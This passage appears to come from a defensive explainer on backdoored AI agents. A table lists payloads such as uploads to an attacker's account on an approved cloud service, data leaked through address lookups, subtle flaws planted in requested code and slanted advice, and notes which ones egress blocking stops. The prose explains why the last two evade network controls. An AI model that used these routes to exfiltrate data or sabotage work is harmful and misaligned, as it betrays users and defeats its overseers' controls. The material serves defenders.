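| Upload to an unapproved address | Yes | Nothing more needed |
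| Upload to an attacker's account on an approved service | Only if the rule specifies the account | Approving individual accounts instead of whole services |
| Data hidden in internet address lookups | Only if the rule also covers lookups | Limiting which names the agent can look up |
| Damage to files on the same machine | No | Limited permissions and backups |
| A subtle flaw in requested code | No | Code review and testing |
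| Slanted advice | No | Comparing the model's answers with those of other models |

For example, a company that keeps its own files on Alibaba Cloud might approve the whole service, which would also allow uploads to a stranger's storage there. Address lookups can leak data too. The SolarWinds backdoor used them to send its victims' network names to the attackers.

The last two payloads are part of the answer the user asked for. When the bank's coding assistant plants a flaw, it returns the code through the same channel as its other work, and the bank's own staff install it. A model that favours one supplier or politician in its advice does not need to contact anyone except the user. An attacker who expects customers to block unapproved connections therefore has a reason to choose one of these payloads over an upload.
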